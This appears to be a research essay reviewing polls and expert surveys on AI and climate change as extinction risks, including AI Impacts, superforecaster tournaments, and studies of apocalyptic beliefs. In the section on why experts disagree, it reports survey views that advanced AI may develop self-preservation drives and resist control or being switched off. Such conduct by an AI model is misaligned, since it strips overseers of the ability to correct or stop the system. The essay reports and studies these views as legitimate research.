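Younger adults are more likely than older adults to worry about both AI and climate change. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov reports an age gap of about the same size for climate change, asteroids, aliens, acts of God and a worldwide inability to have children, but no gap for nuclear weapons or world war.

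Young people seem to worry more about extinction in general. In the same poll, 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 29% of the oldest group. Thirty percent of the younger group thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest. But young people were not more worried about nuclear weapons, so general pessimism cannot be the whole explanation. Older people may still fear nuclear weapons because they lived through the Cold War.

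Young Britons were more likely than Britons overall to pick climate change as a likely cause of extinction even before the current argument about AI. In 2016, 39% of young people picked it, compared with 31% of all Britons, according to YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016). In the 2024 British survey, older people were also less likely to name climate change. Elsey and Moss's statistical model implies that if 58% of people of one age named it, about 51% of people 20 years older would.

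If worry about AI and worry about climate change vary with age in the same way, that alone creates some correlation between them. In a population that is half young and half old, where 60% of the young and 30% of the old worry about each risk, the correlation would be about 0.09 even if the two worries were unrelated within each age group. Researchers need to compare people of the same age to find out whether anything besides age links the two worries.

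### Threats and fears short of extinction

International surveys usually ask whether a risk is serious, without mentioning extinction. In July and August 2023 the research firm GlobeScan surveyed 29,565 people in 31 countries and territories. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* reports that 64% called climate change a "very serious" global challenge and 26% said the same of AI.

A year later, the gap was much smaller in a survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. It was conducted for The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 76% agreed that climate change was a significant threat, while 71% said the same of pandemics and 60% of AI. Despite the title, some people may have called AI a significant threat because they expected it to take their jobs, since 81% were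 worried about job losses from automation.

The two surveys covered different countries, and many people who think a threat is significant would not call it very serious, so the results don't show that alarm about AI more than doubled in a year. The Elders' survey also doesn't show how closely concerns about AI and climate change are related. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% must have called both significant threats, because 76% and 60% add up to 136%. The overlap could be as high as 60%. If the concerns were unrelated, it would be about 46%, which is well inside that range.

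The most recent American survey covering both risks appears to reverse the order. Chapman University asks Americans every year how much they fear each item on a long list, and it conducted the 2026 survey in the spring. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, both above climate change. Fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships ranked just below climate change.

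This was the first time that any fear of AI had reached Chapman's top ten, but the list of fears seems to have changed. The alphabetical list in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) has only one entry beginning with AI, about replacing people in the workforce. The 2026 survey included at least five AI fears, and the two highest were about politics and the economy. AI's rise in the ranking may therefore be due as much to the added questions as to an increase in fear.

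In 2025, more Americans were already afraid or very afraid of AI replacing workers (49.2%) than of climate change affecting where they live (41.5%). The corresponding figures in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) were 46.8% and 38.4%, so both rose by two or three points. However, the climate question was about local effects, while the AI question was about the whole workforce. Far more Americans expect climate change to do great harm to the world than to their own community, so the local wording probably made climate change look less frightening by comparison.

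The Chapman survey also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. But in YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Frequent users in 2023 may have been an unusual group, since AI chatbots were still new to most people. Alternatively, familiarity with AI may reduce fears about its effects on daily life but not fears about extinction.

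### Does the public think climate change will cause extinction?

Estimates of how many people believe climate change will cause human extinction vary as much as the estimates for AI. Schmall, in *Most people believe climate change will cause humanity's extinction*, reported for the news agency SWNS in 2019 that 75% of 2,000 Americans believed climate change would eventually lead to human extinction. This figure deserves little weight because "eventually" sets no time limit, and a bibliography entry for the article has an unfilled placeholder instead of the pollster's name, so the entry gives no way to judge how the sample was chosen. Later surveys with known methods produced much lower figures.

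In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and more than half agreed that "humanity is doomed". Respondents might have agreed out of despair, or because they expected civilization to collapse, without believing that every human would die. The survey is therefore better evidence of distress about the climate than of belief in extinction, and its results can't be generalized from this age group to the whole public.

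YouGov's April 2023 poll asked about likelihood as well as concern. According to a radio station's summary, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), 53% of Americans thought there was a good chance that climate change would end humanity, and 44% thought the same of AI. But in a December 2025 survey of 1,126 American adult citizens, a quarter thought it very or somewhat likely that climate change would cause human extinction, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*.

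Some of this fall may be real. Between May and December 2025, the share of Republicans who expected climate change to do serious damage to the global economy dropped from 48% to 29%. But the questions asked alongside the extinction question also changed. In 2023 respondents judged one cause of extinction after another, so those alarmed about the climate could only show it by saying that extinction was likely. In December 2025 they could also say that climate change was likely to damage the global economy (58% did), displace large numbers of people (57%) or submerge cities (56%). They therefore had less reason to call extinction likely just to express alarm.

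The December survey better measures how many Americans literally expect climate change to end humanity. At least a third of its respondents thought climate change was likely to cause serious economic damage but did not think it was likely to cause human extinction.

The quarter who expected extinction from climate change is close to the 27% of registered voters who told The Argument's pollster in mid-2026 that extinction from AI was likely. The samples, dates and wording differ, so we cannot tell from these two figures which belief is more common. But they suggest that climate change's large lead on lists and in unprompted answers comes more from familiarity with the danger than from a widespread belief that it will kill everyone.

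## What AI researchers, forecasters and climate scientists expect

Experts agree far more about climate change than about AI. Nearly all climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, and few specialists expect the warming itself to wipe out humanity. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in October 2023, and 15% took part.

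The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists separate results for three questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the wording that Kestin and Soares later adapted. Each person answered one of the three, chosen at random.

| Possible cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
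| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Even so, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

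The answers suggest the same conjunction fallacy that YouGov reported among the public. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, yet respondents gave it the higher mean estimate, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The survey is now three years old, and forecasts of AI progress were already changing quickly when it was taken. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years, the same as in 2016.

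### Who answered, and how much they know

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the survey from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions reflected a "doomer" perspective. Some questions, including the general one about good and bad outcomes, told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would one day exist. The three questions in the table did not, and their medians were just as high or higher, so the assumption cannot explain the 5%.

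Other critics suspected that the respondents were not representative of AI researchers. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, and researchers who share that view might be more willing to respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates.

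AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the objection that the survey drew mostly researchers who were already worried about AI. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had given these impacts little or no thought, so an excess of worried respondents cannot have produced the result.

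However, if people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the estimate probably owes little to expertise in AI. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters and that small changes in a question's wording alter their answers. AI Impacts also admits that it doesn't know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, since the questions also cover disempowerment. It defends the survey mainly as a refutation of people who used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey does refute that claim, but it is weak evidence that the true risk is anywhere near 5%.

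### Why experts disagree

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it below 1%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and AI safety researchers to learn why estimates differ so widely, and found that their beliefs clustered into two worldviews.

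People with the first worldview see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People with the second see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and they expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation. The disagreement is also about timing, since 42% of the sample thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to worry about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

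The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

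Reading about AI safety may make people worry, but worry could also come first and lead them to read about it. The sample included AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge, who know the vocabulary because they chose a career based on the concern. The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. 63% of the sample were unfamiliar with the term, yet 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so some people must have held the idea without knowing its name.

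Field also had participants read one of four short texts, ranging from a vivid account of the dangers to an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for doubt, reading them should probably have changed opinions more, although reading one excerpt for a few minutes is a weak test.

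### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team based at University College London. In summer 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than requesting probabilities. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, placing some answers in more than one.

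| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---:|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. Someone who wrote about losing control of AI might have had extinction in mind, but could have been counted under "alignment and control". Adding that category and those for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment gives at most 12%, so few researchers put existential risk first, however the answers are counted. Other worries also had low shares, with even the most common reaching only 10.6%.

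This result is compatible with a median estimate of 5%. A researcher may think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is certain to spread false information, and worry more about the harm that is already happening. The AI Impacts survey contains both patterns. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86% of researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

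AI Impacts also asked its respondents directly about extinction, while respondents to the London survey had to raise it themselves. Elsey and Moss similarly did not prompt the British public to think of AI.

Karanam, one of the London researchers, overstates the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey asked each person for only one main worry, so it could not show that researchers were unconcerned about existential threat.

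O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities implies they have privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts replies that its own methods are stronger, citing a response rate of 15% against 4% for the London survey. But the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% includes only the responses that the London team kept for analysis. A fairer comparison is with the share of people the London team emailed who started the survey, which was about 7.6%, still only half the AI Impacts rate.

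Both surveys cover only a minority of the people contacted, but in both, as in Field's, respondents' concerns about AI varied with their expectations about AGI. In the London survey, 51% of researchers thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### Forecasters

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, are much less worried about AI than experts are. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought the two groups together between June and October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Their estimates were proportionally closer for a catastrophe, at 20% and 9%. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, defines a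 catastrophe in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

The median estimated probability of extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally, and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters.

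Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their median forecasts as 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for biological pathogens and 0.05% for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. These add up to about 8%. The median for a catastrophe of any kind was 9%, which leaves roughly one percentage point for all other causes, including climate change. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters considered a climate catastrophe on this scale unlikely.

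The organizers rewarded participants for good arguments as well as good forecasts, hoping they would persuade each other. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that participants' beliefs hardly converged and that they disagreed most about AI. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI examined it together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

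It is hard to know which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The experts in the tournament were not a neutral sample of their fields, as 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

In newer forecasts, the estimated risk depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if it were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the second scenario, experts put the chance of a catastrophe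 from any cause at 15%, so they saw AI as the largest source of danger. The institute again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so these experts must consider extinction less likely still.

People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe give much higher numbers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would not be unusual in this group. The group probably leans toward high estimates, because people rarely devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. In the discussion of the results, one critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing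 their outlook. Some respondents thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction, including one who put extinction below 10%.

### Climate scientists

Researchers usually ask climate scientists about the causes and extent of warming rather than the probability of extinction. Climate scientists agree almost completely about the causes. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called the human influence on warming unequivocal. That year Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry examined a random sample of 3,000 climate papers published since 2012 and found only four that were sceptical of human causation. Many of the others took no explicit position, as one would expect when scientists consider a question settled.

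Climate scientists are also pessimistic about how far warming will go. In 2024 The Guardian contacted 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports, and 380 replied. Almost 80% expected warming of at least 2.5°C above pre-industrial levels this century, and nearly half expected at least 3°C. Only 6% expected the world to meet the international target of 1.5°C.

The IPCC gives no probability for human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord is one of the few writers to put numbers on the risks from both climate change and AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values. These estimates are easier to compare than figures from separate surveys because he made both in the same way. However, they are one person's judgement, and Ord is neither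 a climate scientist nor an AI researcher.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have concentrated on modest warming and have studied warming above 3°C much less than its likelihood warrants. They also argue against considering only the direct effects of heat, because failed harvests, disease and war could reinforce one another, and a society weakened by one disaster would be less able to recover from the next.

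Kemp and colleagues' argument is a reason to be less confident in low estimates of the probability of extinction, and to study the worst cases. They do not claim that extinction is likely, and a gap in the research cannot show that the probability is high. Dietterich similarly calls for funding to assess each AI risk carefully instead of polling researchers for guesses.

### Where the public and experts differ

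Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, but they also think a major AI-driven disaster is more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public gave a 35% chance. Experts expect AI to become more powerful than the public does, which may explain both differences.

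The order is reversed for extinction. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked American registered voters and researchers who had published at the top three machine-learning conferences about 18 scenarios. These ranged from biased hiring to human extinction, and included one in which AI's energy use destabilizes the climate. Respondents used separate sliders to rate how likely each scenario was "in the next decade or two" and how much it would affect society.

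Voters and experts both considered the existential scenarios (an AI dictatorship, the collapse of civilization and extinction) much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more severe. Voters rated the existential scenarios as more likely than experts did, and gave higher ratings overall for likelihood and impact across the 18 scenarios. They were also more inclined to want AI development slowed.

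Both groups used the same sliders, so the format alone cannot explain the gap. A bigger problem is that only 118 of the 8,000 experts the researchers emailed in October 2023 finished the survey, a response rate of about 1.5%, so unusually worried or unusually relaxed experts could have distorted the result. The gap also doesn't show which group is right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may play down dangers their own work could create, or that voters may exaggerate the risk from frightening subjects such as terrorism.

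Voters also judged the likelihood of each scenario less independently than experts did. Voters who thought terrorist misuse of AI likely tended to expect geopolitical conflict too, and those who expected geopolitical conflict tended to expect the collapse of civilization or extinction. Some voters may generally expect the worst, or they may know too little about the scenarios to tell them apart.

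## The view that people who disregard climate change also disregard AI

Some voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey seemed to expect the worst from one AI scenario after another. If such people exist, there are probably also people who dismiss every warning, whether it concerns AI, the climate or anything else. On this view, someone who dismisses both risks responds to all frightening claims about the future in the same way, and the details of AI or climate science have little influence on that response.

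### Why one person might dismiss both

Nobody alive has experienced the worst outcome of climate change or AI, and most people expect those outcomes to be years or decades away. Both dangers are abstract, since nobody can see "the climate" or "superintelligence" the way they can see a burning house. Both arise from the combined activity of many people and companies, so few individuals feel responsible. Taking either risk seriously also requires sacrifices, which may include supporting higher fuel taxes or giving up an AI tool that makes one's job easier.

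A person who copes with one of these threats by not thinking about it could easily treat the other the same way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an article about winning public support for AI regulation, argues that people "don't react well" to hearing about existential risk from AI, and gives as its first reason a universal tendency to avoid reminders of death. Warnings of climate catastrophe could trigger the same avoidance. Optimists who trust that clever people will fix things in time may also see little reason to examine either danger. Others who remember failed predictions of disaster may conclude that experts and journalists always exaggerate, which is roughly how Toby Young treats both risks in his column.

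Doubt about the future may matter as much as fear of it. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to choose repeatedly between saving one person alive today for certain and taking a chance, from 0% to 100%, of saving ten people in a future generation. Choosing the future group would save more lives on average whenever the chance was above 10%. Participants required a higher chance the further away the future group was, over periods from 100 to 100,000 years. Later experiments in the same series, which had 5,095 participants in all, suggested that doubt about whether help will work reduces concern for future people. The researchers found less support for the reverse explanation, that people who already don't care use doubt as an excuse.

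Law and colleagues offer this as one reason why people rarely prioritize long-term threats such as unaligned AI. They also cite earlier research in which doubts about the threat from climate change made people less willing to protect the environment. But a participant who chose to save one person today could have fully accepted that a danger was real and still preferred the life they were sure of saving. Many people who fear AI also expect the danger within their own lifetimes, so discounting distant generations would have little effect on their concern.

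More generally, these mechanisms cannot explain why some people dismiss both risks and others dismiss neither if everyone is equally prone to them. If all Americans avoided thoughts of death to the same degree, the country as a whole might neglect both AI and climate change, but a person's view of one would not help predict their view of the other. The shared-disposition view requires that people differ in how prone they are to the tendency, and that these differences strongly influence both attitudes.

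If a single trait, such as optimism, is the only thing connecting two attitudes, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between the attitudes is the product of the trait's correlations with each. A trait that has a correlation of 0.3 with each attitude, which is respectable in psychology, therefore produces a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 between them. To produce the correlation of 0.19 in the invented table of climate and AI dismissal, the trait would need a correlation of about 0.44 with each.

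### What climate dismissal looks like

The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University use a well-tested questionnaire to sort Americans into six groups by their views on climate change, from the Alarmed to the Dismissive. The Dismissive have made up about a tenth of American adults in recent years. Most of them believe that global warming is not happening or that humans are not causing it, and many call it a hoax. A short version of the questionnaire has four questions, about how important global warming is to the respondent, how worried they are, and how much they think it will harm them personally and future generations.

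Yale distinguishes the Dismissive from the Doubtful, who are less certain, and from the Disengaged, who know little about climate change and rarely think about it. If people were avoiding the subject because it reminded them of death, they should mostly be among the Disengaged. The Dismissive have firm opinions, and many follow the subject closely. Avoidance is therefore a poor explanation for climate dismissal as Yale measures it, and distrust of alarm is a better one.

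But people can distrust warnings about one risk without distrusting warnings about the other. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on assessing extreme risks in public debate, criticizes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering. *Nature* has published a great deal of the research behind concern about climate change. Its editors were also worried about AI's present harms and wanted people to discuss those instead. If they had a general dislike of alarm, it must have mattered less to them than their judgement of the particular case.

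No test as established as Yale's four questions identifies people who dismiss AI risk. The simplest way to look for an overlap is to ask those four questions and a question about extinction from AI in the same survey. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 Dismissive people. If half of them also dismissed AI risk, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the survey could detect a large overlap but not a small one.

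### Beliefs about the end of the world

The best evidence for a general disposition comes from *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive…* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. The paper reports six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a main study of 1,409 Americans. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan for the main study before collecting its data.

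Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team used the pilot studies to develop a 25-item questionnaire that measures five dimensions of belief. In the main study, Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people completed the questionnaire. Each participant then answered questions about one category of global risk: how severe it was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it.

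| Dimension | What it measures | How people with higher scores responded to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Judged it more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Human causation | Whether human actions will cause the end | Judged it more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Divine causation | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
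| Personal control | How much influence the respondent feels over the end | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. These people took the risk they read about more seriously than other participants did. In UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet says that they "care deeply" about the future, contrary to earlier suggestions that people who expect an apocalypse have no reason to plan ahead. The belief was generally more common among younger participants, which fits the finding that young adults worry more about both AI and climate change. But among evangelicals and Muslims, older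 people were at least as likely to hold it.

The results for divine causation suggest how one belief could lead a person to neglect both risks without denying either. Someone who believes that God alone will decide when the world ends can accept everything climate scientists say and still see no point in costly measures to prevent a catastrophe. They would have the same reason to oppose costly measures against AI. A poll that asked only about policy might not distinguish this fatalism from dismissal of the risks.

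Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the researchers were puzzled by people who welcome the end, because they tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme action. The pattern remained after accounting for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. It may partly reflect what counted as extreme action. Felton lists three options: spending 10% of American GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. Someone who looks forward to the end of the present world might like overthrowing the government for its own sake, so support for these measures is an imperfect sign that a person wants to reduce a risk.

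The five categories of risk were economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives examples of each. The environmental category covered natural disasters and failure to deal with climate change, and the technological category covered disinformation and AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a single category, so nobody in the main study rated both environmental and technological risk, and its data cannot show whether the two ratings are correlated.

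The correlation between how severe people think environmental risks are and how severe they think technological risks are can be estimated indirectly. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.15, or about 0.39. If the same combination of beliefs predicted the severity of both kinds of risk equally well, it would create a weak positive correlation between them of 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.15. This estimate may be too high for the American public, because the researchers deliberately recruited from religious groups with very different ideas about the apocalypse, and greater variety in beliefs tends to strengthen correlations.

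The dimensions still predicted responses to risk after Billet's team controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism and other traits, so the beliefs are not just a by-product of an anxious temperament or a political outlook. The survey cannot show whether expecting the end makes people take risks seriously, or whether being alarmed by climate change and AI makes people expect the end. Participants also meant different things by "the end of the world". Billet told DW that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilization, and others the destruction of the Earth.

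### Why worries about AI go together

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from low-quality content and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems themselves. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. The researchers ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few tendencies that underlie many answers, and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation.

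These two findings are almost the same. If every pair among 16 items had a correlation of exactly 0.48, the strongest common component would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%, of the variation. A person who worries a lot about AI scams probably also worries about AI-controlled weapons. Travis M. concludes that people have an overall level of concern about AI.

Most participants were fairly concerned. The median score was 2.63 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant "somewhat concerned", and three-quarters of participants averaged above 2. Demographic traits explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. Age, income, education, political outlook and self-reported knowledge of AI made no significant difference when the researchers analyzed all the traits together.

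All 16 questions were about AI, so the correlation between people's answers does not show a general tendency to worry, which would presumably cover climate change too. Someone who dislikes AI, distrusts the companies that make it, or uses it every day and keeps running into its faults would give high ratings throughout, without necessarily worrying about anything else. Some of the correlation may also come from people repeating the same answer out of habit.

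The survey didn't ask about climate change, or even about data centres' use of energy and water, which Travis M. lists among the concerns that became more prominent during the research. To find out whether the common factor reflects worry about AI specifically or worry in general, the researchers would have needed to include several unrelated dangers, such as climate change, nuclear war and crime. If those ratings had risen and fallen with the AI ratings, that would have been strong evidence for the shared-disposition view.

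Political outlook strongly predicts Americans' views on climate change, but it didn't predict overall concern about AI in this sample. This is also evidence against a broad disposition to disregard both risks.

### The missing correlation

No published study appears to report the correlation, among individuals, between belief that AI could cause human extinction and concern about climate change. Several surveys have asked about both, but the totals for each question barely constrain the correlation. For example, the totals from YouGov's second poll of April 2023 are compatible with any correlation from about −0.36 to 0.89.

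The nearest thing to a direct test comes from research on longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire to measure how far ordinary people hold this view, with items such as "people today can improve the long-term future", and also asked participants how worried they were about several threats to humanity's survival. A lack of care for future generations could plausibly lead people to disregard both climate change and AI, because it gives them less reason to worry about either risk.

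In the first study, 397 Americans rated each threat separately. People who scored higher on longtermism were slightly more concerned about climate change (a correlation of 0.20) and about AI (0.14). By the multiplication rule, longtermism would contribute only 0.20 × 0.14, or about 0.03, to the correlation between the two concerns.

Even that small link did not appear in the later studies. In the second study, 402 people rated how likely each threat was to be the cause if humanity died out in the next 100 years. Longtermism correlated with higher ratings for climate change (0.25) but not for AI (−0.08, indistinguishable from zero). When participants ranked the threats by how much they worried about them, the correlation for AI was clearly negative (−0.20). Ranking exaggerates such differences, much as a limit on picks does. But in the third study, 903 people again rated their concern about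 each threat separately, and longtermism correlated with greater concern about the threats in general, except AI.

Caring about future generations seems to make people more concerned about climate change without reliably making them more concerned about AI. The participants had signed up to an online panel, and in the first two studies Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about three to one, so the samples probably included few people who dismissed climate change. That would weaken any correlation that depends on such people. The studies also date from 2023 or earlier, when many participants may never have considered AI a danger to future generations, so a newer survey might get a different result.

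Syropoulos and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone could calculate the correlation between the two concerns. A new survey would not need to be large either. For one of their later studies, the researchers calculated that 462 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, the size of the link that Billet's results suggest. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* outlines a project on how the public responds to extreme hazards, but its examples, which include AI, asteroids and super-volcanoes, do not include climate change.

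The wording of such a survey would matter a great deal, because people can be anxious about AI without fearing extinction. Tahir (2025) measured anxiety about climate change and AI in the same 586 students in *The Effects of Generation Anxiety on Post-Secondary Mental Health Outcomes*. But the thesis treats AI anxiety mainly as the fear of losing work to machines or of failing to learn how to use them, and job security was prominent when students described their worries about AI in their own words. A student could be very anxious in this sense and still find talk of extinction absurd. The thesis also found that financial anxiety was the strongest predictor of depression, anxiety and stress. Students who are short of money might worry more about everything, and that alone could make their anxieties about AI and the climate correlate.

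Another problem with general questions about AI is that some people worry about AI because of its effect on the climate. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* reports that 41% of Americans are very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. People who care about the climate may therefore express concern about AI because of the electricity that data centres use. If a survey asked only about "concern about AI", their answers would look like evidence of a general tendency to worry about both risks. To tell these explanations apart, the survey would have to ask specifically about extinction, and preferably about AI's energy use as well.

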